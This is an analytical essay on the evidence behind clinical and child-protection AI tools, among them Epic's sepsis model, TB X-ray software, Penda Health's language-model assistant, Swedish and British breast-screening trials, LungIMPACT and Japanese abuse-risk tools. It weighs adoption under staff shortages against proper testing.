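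The new version performed better than the original at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the original model developed sepsis. A few hours' warning could also be valuable, since early treatment saves lives. But the workload is still heavy. If each alert took five minutes to check, staff at Michigan would need nearly three hours for every case caught within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, but this does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

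The 60% figure also overstates how many cases the model catches, because it excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against relying on scores for such patients. If they count as missed, the model catches about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Staff may well spot many of these cases anyway, since they are already examining the patients at that point.

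By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. They might have kept the weaker model because they lacked the technical staff to install and tune the new one. A need for extra help on the wards does not explain that choice.

Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care. Adopting a tool before testing it can therefore make it harder to test properly later. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

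Even the first version may have helped when someone acted on its alerts. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth. For half of them, the alert went to an emergency pharmacist as well as the clinicians. Those patients typically got antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival instead of 3.0, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The pharmacist may have contributed as much as the model to these results, and a hospital with no spare pharmacist could not do the same.

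### Did COVID-19 lower the standard?

The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful test of whether pressure on hospitals weakens their standards for using AI, because demand for care rose within weeks. In April 2020, STAT reported that dozens of US hospitals were using Epic's deterioration index to help identify COVID-19 patients who might become critically ill. Epic had built the score before the pandemic, and nobody had yet published an external validation in these patients.

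Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan later tested the score on 392 COVID-19 stays and reported an AUC of 0.79. At a high threshold, it flagged 14% of patients. Of those flagged, 74% went on to need intensive care or a ventilator, or died, but the score missed 61% of all patients who had one of these outcomes. It was reasonably good at identifying some patients in danger, but a low score was weak grounds for moving someone to a bed with less monitoring. Hospitals that used the score early could not have known how reliable its high or low values were.

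Pressure clearly contributed to the hospitals' use of the index, but so did its inclusion in software they already had. A new model would have needed weeks of technical work at a time when staff were overwhelmed.

Researchers also rushed out new models. Laure Wynants and colleagues repeatedly updated their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, and the final version covers studies up to February 2021. They examined 606 evaluations of models that predicted who was at risk of the disease or how it would progress, and rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. The most common fault was too little data. Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021) examined 62 studies of AI that read chest X-rays and scans for signs of COVID-19, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some studies had used X-rays of young children as the healthy comparison, so a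 model could score well by learning to tell children from adults.

Many prediction models were poor before the pandemic. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2021) reviewed machine-learning models for many diseases, published in 2018 and 2019, and rated 87% of the analyses at high risk of bias. The two reviews covered different kinds of models, but their similar rates suggest that the pandemic mainly increased the amount of weak research rather than lowering the quality of the typical study. Hospitals never used most of the published models, so the deterioration index, which they did use on patients, is better evidence that pressure lowers the standard for use.

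Researchers could still do good work quickly. Within a year of the first wave, the British consortium ISARIC4C published a model for predicting deterioration in covid-19 patients. It used data from almost 75,000 patients in 260 hospitals and tested the model across regions. The model was among the few that Wynants and colleagues considered promising. The consortium had a research plan ready before the pandemic began.

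### Sepsis alerts tested on patient outcomes

Some sepsis tools have stronger evidence. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, ran in five hospitals for two years. Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) found that it identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and agreed with 38% of those they evaluated.

In a companion study, Roy Adams and colleagues followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, or about one fewer death for every 30 patients.

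However, the study compared quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. On a busy shift, doctors may be slower both to confirm alerts and to provide other care, so patients could die more often even if the alerts made no difference. Clinicians may also confirm obvious cases quickly and hesitate over confusing ones, which are harder to treat. Adjusting for vital signs and test results removes only part of this problem. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the company that sells the system.

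Johns Hopkins had its own researchers to develop, install and study TREWS, so the tool was probably not a response to a staff shortage. A hospital that buys it without similar research support may get worse results.

The best trial evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a much simpler tool. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2024) studied an electronic alert in about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert ran silently until the researchers switched it on, at a randomly chosen time for each group of wards. It used breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, which nurses already check. After adjustment, patients on wards with active alerts were 15% less likely to die within 90 days. A hospital with too few people to validate a complex model could start with a rule like this one, although its nurses would still need time to respond to the alerts.

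## Is AI better than no clinician?

The case for using AI before it is fully validated is strongest in the many clinics in Africa and Asia that have no doctor or radiologist to fall back on. A hospital with a poor sepsis alert, by contrast, still has nurses on the ward. Where nobody can read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, software that reads them is probably better than nothing. It is still unclear whether language models that advise on patients' care are also better than nothing, because the main trials in African clinics all had trained health workers present.

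### Chest X-rays with nobody to read them

More than 10 million people develop tuberculosis (TB) each year, and health programmes miss millions of them. Many have no symptoms they would mention to a nurse, but an X-ray may still show that something is wrong. Health workers can take a portable X-ray machine to a village, but the images are of little use without someone to read them.

Computer-aided detection software gives each image an abnormality score, usually from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1. Scott (2025) explains that the screening programme chooses a threshold, and that anyone who scores above it should have a laboratory test, usually on sputum. A false alarm therefore leads to an extra test rather than months of unnecessary treatment. A woman with TB who scores below the threshold goes home undiagnosed, as she would have without the screening, though a negative result might persuade her to ignore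 a later cough.

The right threshold depends on how common TB is and how many sputum tests the programme can afford. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* applied one product to 61,848 X-rays from Kenya's 2016 national survey. With the threshold set to catch 95% of cases, the estimated specificity was 83.3%. About 0.5% of the people surveyed had confirmed TB. The table applies these figures to 10,000 people, then applies the same assumed accuracy to an invented clinic for people with coughs, where one in ten has TB.

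| Per 10,000 people screened | Kenyan survey | Invented cough clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with TB | 50 | 1,000 |
| Cases caught | 48 | 950 |
| Cases missed | 2 | 50 |
| False alarms | 1,662 | 1,503 |
| Sputum tests per case caught | 36 | 2.6 |

A programme with only 1,000 sputum tests for 10,000 villagers would have to raise the threshold and miss more cases. The cough clinic would probably have more false alarms than the table shows, because other lung diseases can also raise the score.

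A programme also cannot copy the threshold from another product. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products on 774 people in South Africa, a third of whom had TB. The AUC was close to 0.9 for the best two products and below 0.8 for three others. Suitable thresholds differed even between versions of the same product, so a software update could change how many cases a clinic misses. *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 toolkit, helps programmes set their own thresholds.

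The number of missed cases is often uncertain. *Optimizing implementation of artificial intelligence-informed digital X-ray screening for tuberculosis* covers 15,375 people screened in Uganda. Staff first offered sputum tests to people whose X-rays the AI scored above 0.5, and later lowered the threshold to 0.1 for research. Of 1,748 people with valid test results, 157 had TB. The researchers had to make assumptions about how many people with scores below 0.1 had TB. If 12,000 people scored that low and one in 200 of them had TB, the screening would have missed 60 cases in that group.

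### What the World Health Organization approved

In 2021 WHO recommended that programmes may use this software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional and based on evaluations of three products, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. With the software set to catch about 90% of cases, its specificity in screening ranged from 23% to 66%, while human readers' ranged from 14% to 63%. The software therefore performed about as well as the people it would replace, but both raised many false alarms.

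Researchers have since tested the products more widely. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) checked three systems on migrants' X-rays against both laboratory results and radiologists' readings. The laboratory results matter because software that repeats radiologists' mistakes would look accurate if compared only with radiologists.

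WHO also changed how it judges products. In 2024 it invited manufacturers to submit their software to an independent test run by FIND, a diagnostics foundation in Geneva. Six products met WHO's standards, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15.

There is less evidence on what happens to patients. Peter MacPherson and colleagues (2021) randomised 1,462 adults with coughs at a clinic in Malawi to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus software-assisted X-ray screening for TB. Within 56 days, 15 people in the X-ray group had started TB treatment, compared with 8 in the HIV-testing group and 5 in the usual-care group. Half of those treated in the X-ray group started within a day, while the median under usual care was 11 days. Earlier treatment should help patients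 and reduce the spread of infection, but the trial was too small to show whether fewer people died.

### A language model checking clinicians in Nairobi

Advising on every kind of illness is much harder than looking for one disease on an X-ray. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship, but they are not doctors. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit. The tool shows green for no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert, but they decide what to do.

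*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of the tool. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics and ran it for the rest without showing them its output. The headline total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

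Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. These reductions are useful, but the published results imply that clinicians with the tool still made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, compared with about 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with about 57%.

The study did not find that patients in the AI group recovered better. About a week after their visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than two in five patients answered the follow-up call. One patient died in each group, and in both cases the tool had raised red alerts. One clinician could not see them because the tool was running silently, and the other may not have seen them because the display was unreliable in the first month.

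The doctors rated care only from the visit notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse the results.

Every patient saw a clinical officer, so the study compared clinicians with and without AI, rather than AI against no care. The tool also needed a lot of support from staff. At first, clinicians who could see the red alerts left about as many unresolved as those who could not. The AI group did better only after Penda fixed technical problems, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with a red alert then fell to 20% in that group, compared with 40% in the group without AI.

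Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. In eight hours of back-to-back visits, a clinician using AI Consult would see about 29 patients instead of 37, which could be a serious problem where people are already queuing.

### Did patients do better in later trials?

A second trial at Penda, published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Treatment failure included deaths and unresolved symptoms.

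After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool. The true effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted estimate, and the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

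Reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI. The tool cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so even a small health benefit could make it good value. Visits with the tool did not take longer this time, and the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Enrolling that many would take more than three years at the pace of this trial.

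The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), many of the same researchers reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 that used an earlier version. That version made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these reached the final notes. In 118 visits, the final notes fully removed a risk that had been in the clinician's first draft.

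Penda's own audit of 100 visits with that version had found no unsafe advice. At a rate of 7.8%, it should have found about eight cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, which is a good reason not to rely on a clinic's own audit alone.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with 21 community health extension workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have only a three-year diploma but are often the main providers in rural public clinics. They wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading the model's feedback. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the patient, and later judged both plans without being told which was which.

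The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model helped them give better care in 95% of visits. But the doctors who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the model's feedback lowered that rate by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The feedback led workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without finding significantly more cases.

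For 59 of these patients, academic doctors also judged the plans from the written records. They thought the model had cut the share of plans with errors from 63% to 48%, while the doctors who had examined the same patients saw a drop from 93% to about 90%. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, such as untreated high blood pressure. But the difference is a reason to be cautious about Penda's error rates, which also came from doctors who read notes without seeing patients.

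The workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Human review may therefore provide little protection if the reviewer isn't trained to recognise bad advice. A patient using a model alone would usually have even less training, and no one to examine her.

### What has the programme in Rwanda measured?

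In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI launched Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028. According to Adegoke's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (2026), it began in Rwanda about a year after the United States shut down its aid agency, USAID. HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries.

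Horizon1000 was to begin testing AI tools in more than 50 Rwandan clinics, for tasks such as transcription, triage and managing appointments, according to Particle.news' *Gates Foundation and OpenAI Launch $50 Million Horizon1000*. Xtalks reports that the programme would judge progress by whether the tools improved patients' care and health workers' daily work. By early December 2026, no figures appeared to have been published on how many clinics were using the tools or whether patients were doing better.

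The funding has grown much faster than the published evidence. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in September the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI for health workers, farmers and teachers. Horizon1000 could still provide good evidence if it chose at random which clinics got the tools first. The 139,000 patients that Mateen mentioned would average only 139 per clinic across 1,000 clinics, although randomising whole clinics would require more patients.

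Research in Rwanda has examined the quality of answers. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 5,000 clinical questions from 101 community health workers. Language models generally gave better answers than local clinicians and cost far less, though they did slightly worse in the local language. This suggests that they could be useful to the country's 58,000 community health workers (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Tours Rwamagana Projects Expanding Access to Healthcare*, 2026), although a good answer is little help if the recommended treatment is unavailable.

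*Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that AI for tracking fevers agreed closely with village health workers in a pilot in four Ugandan districts. Agreement alone does not show that either was right.

### Do poorer patients get less-tested care?

Critics worry that companies will try out tools on patients who have little choice, and that donors will buy software when they could have paid for staff. *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA* (Rinaldi, 2026) points out that a month before Horizon1000 began, the Gates Foundation had reported the first rise in child deaths this century, amid cuts to aid. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Bishop that efficiency gains from AI cannot make up for the billions governments have cut.

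Horizon1000's budget averages $50,000 per clinic, which would probably pay a Rwandan nurse for several years. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one doctor to a public clinic improved the quality of care and patients' outcomes. No AI tool tested at Penda or in Kano has clearly improved outcomes. Where trained staff are out of work, hiring them may therefore well be the better use of the money.

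Researchers have tested TB software on patients in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda, and WHO now requires an independent assessment. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model with less outside scrutiny. The claim that poorer patients get less-tested tools is therefore not true of TB software. It is stronger for language models, especially if donors take a tool tested with clinical officers and give it to community health workers or directly to patients.

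Bill Gates argues that waiting until AI has benefited rich countries would deepen inequality, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). Rwandan officials say the tools are meant to support clinical decisions and reduce paperwork. Since 2023, the country's health ministry has also been trying to quadruple its health workforce in four years, so it is not relying on software alone. Kenya's health ministry approved the first Penda study, which let local clinicians and officials see the tool's results before wider use.

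Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who uses AI Consult, told NPR that the tool prompted her to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult. She finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

Other African clinicians are more cautious. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active." The Devex opinion article *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* warned against "premature celebration" of the first Penda study. Some of Penda's clinicians asked for advice that better reflected Kenyan guidelines and the drugs they had in stock, including for meningitis and heart attacks.

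## Where were better tests demanded despite a shortage?

Short-staffed services sometimes insist on a proper test before they rely on AI. Researchers ran large randomised trials of AI for breast screening in Sweden and for chest X-rays in England, and a Japanese government agency tested a child protection tool on 100 cases before offering it nationwide. The Swedish AI did well. The English one sped up one step but didn't get patients diagnosed sooner, and the Japanese one was wrong so often that the agency shelved it.

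### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two breast radiologists normally read each one, since the second may notice a cancer the first missed. Breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, so software that could replace some second readings would be a great help. It could also do serious harm, because a woman whose cancer goes unnoticed gets a clear result and has little reason to see a doctor until she finds a lump.

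The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The appointment was the same in both groups. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software.

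Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, then reported interval cancers, which are found after a clear result and before the next screening. Radiologists may have missed these cancers on the mammogram, or the cancers may have grown quickly afterwards. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so their number is a good measure of whether screening works.

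| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. If a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, that saves about 970 hours, or nearly six months of one person's full-time work. Radiologists also found 29% more cancers in that group, without a higher rate of false alarms.

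The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would be acceptable if its rate of interval cancers was less than 20% above the standard rate. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. The trial does not prove that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers, and Lund University's headline about "fewer missed cancer cases" slightly overstates the result.

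The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. Lund University says the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is encouraging. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer of them at the next screening.

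The results on interval cancers came out almost five years after the first woman joined the trial. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, and her colleagues gave hospitals some reassurance sooner by publishing a planned safety check in 2023, covering about 80,000 of the women. By the time Lund University announced the final results, many Swedish regions had already started using AI-supported screening.

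The trial mainly disadvantaged the women in the standard group, because radiologists would have found some of their cancers sooner with AI. But if the software had missed cancers, only the women in the AI group would have been harmed.

### Why Britain is running its own trial

British experts had good reason to distrust early AI results. In 2021 Karoline Freeman and colleagues reviewed the research for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening. In five small studies, AI was more accurate than a single radiologist. In three larger studies, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists working together.

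The Department of Health and Social Care (2025) announced in February 2025 that nearly 700,000 women would take part in a trial at 30 sites. The trial is called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). The official registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 and describes three ways of reading mammograms:

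| Group | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Standard screening | Two human experts |
| AI as second reader | One human expert, then AI |
| AI triage | One human expert if AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, two if it is high |

If the readers disagree about whether a woman needs more tests, a third expert or a panel decides. A very high AI score also sends the images to that expert or panel.

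Every centre will use all three methods, and researchers will randomly choose one for each clinic day. This is much simpler than assigning women one by one, because staff follow a single procedure all day. Women take part unless they opt out.

The AI cannot read some mammograms, for example because the woman has breast implants. Two people will read those as usual, but the researchers will still count the woman in the AI group. The results should therefore reflect how AI would perform in the whole screening service, including the cases it cannot read.

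MASAI leaves several questions open for Britain. It tested one AI product in one part of Sweden, where women have mammograms more often than in Britain. British women between 50 and 70 usually go three years between screenings, so a missed cancer has longer to grow. In EDITH, researchers will randomly assign each centre one of several AI tools. Near the end of the trial, they will run the participating companies' tools on its stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine. They will also compare results by age, ethnicity, breast density and deprivation.

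The researchers want AI to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and will accept at most two more recalls for further tests per 1,000. Most recalled women do not have cancer. The researchers will also count interval cancers over three years and cancers found at the next screening, which should help show how many of the additional cancers AI had merely found early.

The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* said the trial was expected to start in April 2025, but when the researchers registered it that November, they planned to enrol the first women in May 2026 and the last in November 2028. They will not have complete figures on interval cancers until some years after that.

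England screens roughly two million women a year. If AI does find one more cancer per 1,000 women, each year that AI is delayed would mean about 2,000 cancers found later than they could have been, although some of those might never have caused harm. The trial itself reduces that number slightly, since two-thirds of its participants, about 440,000 women, will have AI-assisted screening.

Britain announced EDITH a year before the final MASAI results, which weaken the case for waiting because they show that AI-supported reading can work safely in a national screening programme. But they do not show which product Britain should buy, and switching products would be difficult once hospitals had cut the number of people trained to read mammograms.

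### Chest X-rays in England

A patient whose GP suspects lung cancer usually has a chest X-ray first. Hospitals are short of staff to report on the images, and AI can move the suspicious ones to the front of the queue. In its 2023 guidance, which now covers 13 products, NICE found no evidence comparing how accurately clinicians read these X-rays with and without the software. It warned that the software could lead to missed cancers or unnecessary CT scans. The software might also increase radiologists' work. Hospitals already using it could continue, but only alongside a clinician's review and as part of an evaluation.

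A patient expert told NICE that people would be happy with the software as long as there was evidence for it.

The government's £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund was supposed to supply some of that evidence. According to NICE, the government and the NHS planned to help hospitals evaluate the tools in use and to combine their data nationally. That was a reasonable way to reconcile the fund with NICE's advice, if the data could show what difference the AI made.

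Ramsay and colleagues saw hospital project teams test the tools on old images and run them in "shadow mode", a form of silent trial, before using them on patients. Staff were supposed to finish their own assessment before they looked at the AI's. Even with these precautions, a problem with one supplier could affect many hospitals, because the ten networks studied chose only two of the 16 suppliers that bid for contracts.

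In March 2026, the evaluators published their results from live use and discussed them in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Where they could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer. Staff reported on suspected cancers within 24 hours more often than on less urgent images, but radiologists would probably report on suspected cancers sooner even without AI.

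The number of people sent for follow-up rose at some hospitals and fell at others, and the evaluators could not tell why. Costs fell after the hospitals introduced the tools, but patients' health barely improved. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospitals could also have affected the figures.

Staff mostly liked the tools and found them reassuring as a second check. One hospital had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

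Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, was most surprised by how poorly equipped many hospitals were to monitor the effects. He was also surprised that this did not seem to have influenced which hospitals got the money, although the fund required them to supply data. A programme meant to fill a gap in the evidence could have given priority to sites with a data analyst.

### A randomised trial of the same idea

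LungIMPACT, which also began in July 2023, gave a much clearer answer. NICE had named it the only study that might settle the important clinical questions. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's results for 93,326 X-rays that GPs requested from five English hospital trusts. Software called qXR examined every X-ray, and radiologists could always see its findings. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report on them immediately.

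| Median time from chest X-ray to | With AI prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to a report clearly improved. The other differences could easily be due to chance, and cancers were no less advanced at diagnosis. For CT scans done within two weeks of the X-ray, the median wait was eight days in both groups.

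Under English guidelines, a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. Of more than 13,000 CT scans in the trial, only 477 took place within 72 hours of the X-ray and 172 on the same day. Many of the 13,000 were for other reasons, but hospitals clearly had trouble providing quick scans. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says in Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next."

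When a service buys AI to deal with a shortage, a common risk is that the AI speeds up a step that isn't the main cause of delay. If a hospital has too few CT appointments, saving 13 hours on the report only moves the patient into the queue for a scan 13 hours earlier.

Staff had done much better in an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers. Radiographers reported on the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan that day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. Only 49 patients had cancer, so the benefit is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that hospitals might help patients more by paying radiographers to report on the spot than by buying software to reorder the queue. Doing both might help even more, but LungIMPACT did not test that.

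LungIMPACT also does not show whether AI helps radiologists notice cancers, because they could see its findings on every day of the trial. In 53 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the AI had flagged something on an X-ray that the radiology report called normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 when the AI and the report both found an abnormality. Some might have been diagnosed earlier if radiologists had trusted the AI more. But the AI may have flagged something unrelated to the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors in the radiology reports.

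Trusting the AI more would also create a lot of work. It disagreed with the radiology report on 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 81% of them. The published summary says 6,750 did need action, but that figure includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed, so the correct number is 4,994.

Products may also differ widely. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* covers a comparison in which different systems often flagged different patients. Some found more tumours than radiologists did, but usually raised many more false alarms.

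The fund could have produced a result like LungIMPACT's much sooner. GPs in England request about 2.2 million chest X-rays a year. If the 66 trusts in the fund handled half of those, it would take them about five weeks to reach the number LungIMPACT used. NHS England could have switched prioritisation on and off by day at all 66 trusts. Researchers would still have had to wait several months to learn which patients had cancer, and the hospitals' difficulty in supplying data would have slowed them down. But the daily switching requires very little effort from staff or patients, and only one person opted out of LungIMPACT.

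### The government expanded the programme anyway

In June 2026, less than three months after the LungIMPACT results, the UK government promised £20 million to bring AI for chest X-rays to every NHS trust in England by 2029. The government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology "proven" and says it has already given more than four million patients a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear.

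In LungIMPACT, 0.6% of X-rays led to a lung cancer diagnosis. At that rate, about 24,000 of those four million people would be diagnosed. For everyone else, the benefit is a quicker all-clear, which is worth having because waiting for a result is stressful. LungIMPACT confirms that prioritisation speeds up reports, but it found no sign that people with cancer were diagnosed or treated sooner, which was the programme's main aim.

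The government also says that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight "for the most complex cases previously". LBC reports that the figures come from 25 trusts. If the four-day average covers all X-rays and the eight-day figure covers only difficult ones, the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Even a fair comparison would measure only reporting time, and LungIMPACT showed that faster reporting was not enough.

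LungIMPACT tested AI only as a way to reorder the queue. Ministers could fairly reply that they are also buying it to give X-rays a second check, but the technology is untested for that purpose. Woznitza and colleagues advise hospitals to leave out prioritisation when they install AI for these X-rays, because it adds cost and complexity. The rollout could follow that advice and still test whether the AI helps radiologists find cancers.

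### Child protection in Japan

Japan's child consultation centres investigate suspected abuse and can take a child into temporary protective custody. Leaving an abused child at home can be fatal, and removing a child without good reason can badly harm a family. Reports of abuse have been rising for years, and officials hoped AI would speed up decisions and reduce the workload.

Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about 1 billion yen on an AI tool to help staff judge whether a child needed protection. Unseen Japan, citing the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, reports that the agency trained the tool on 5,000 cases of confirmed abuse and did not intend it to replace staff. When the agency tested the tool on 100 cases, its results were reportedly wrong in 62.

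The agency then shelved the tool. *Lessons from a Japanese fiasco on AI tool for child abuse detection* (Sakamaki, 2025) describes the decision as a delay to the national rollout, so the agency may try again.

A test of 100 cases was large enough for this decision. With 62 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from 52% to 71%, and a tool that is wrong half the time is useless for deciding whether a child is safe. Staff presumably judged what counted as an error, and they make mistakes too, but they are unlikely to have misjudged most of the 62. Even at two hours per case, one person could check all 100 in about five weeks.

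The same test would have been much too small to show that the tool was safe. Even if it had made no errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could still have been about 3%, so a centre that used it for 1,000 children might misjudge 30 of them. A short-staffed service can therefore use a small test to reject a bad tool, but it needs far more cases to show that a tool is safe enough to trust.

The agency could also have saved money by testing an early version, since it probably did not need to build a system costing 1 billion yen to run a test.

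### The tool in Mie prefecture

Mie, a prefecture in central Japan, had already put a similar tool into use. In January 2019 it announced that some of its local offices would get devices with AI, developed with support from a national research institute (*AI to help tackle child abuse cases in Japan prefecture* (2019)). The tool would estimate the risk of further abuse from details such as where a child's injuries were, who was in the family and what the parents said (METI Journal (2019)).

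Mie introduced the system in 2020. It used data from about 13,000 past cases and showed staff how often children in similar cases had gone into temporary custody, according to The Japan Times (2023).

In February 2022, after people noticed bruises on a girl in the city of Tsu, officials spoke to her and her mother. The tool gave a figure of 39%, and officials left the girl at home and planned occasional visits. NTD's *Girl Dies From Abuse After AI System Suggested Protective Custody Was Unnecessary* and Fox News report that officials also left her there because they did not think the bruises came from abuse and the mother seemed willing to accept guidance. The girl died in 2023, aged four, and in June police arrested her mother on suspicion of causing the fatal injuries.

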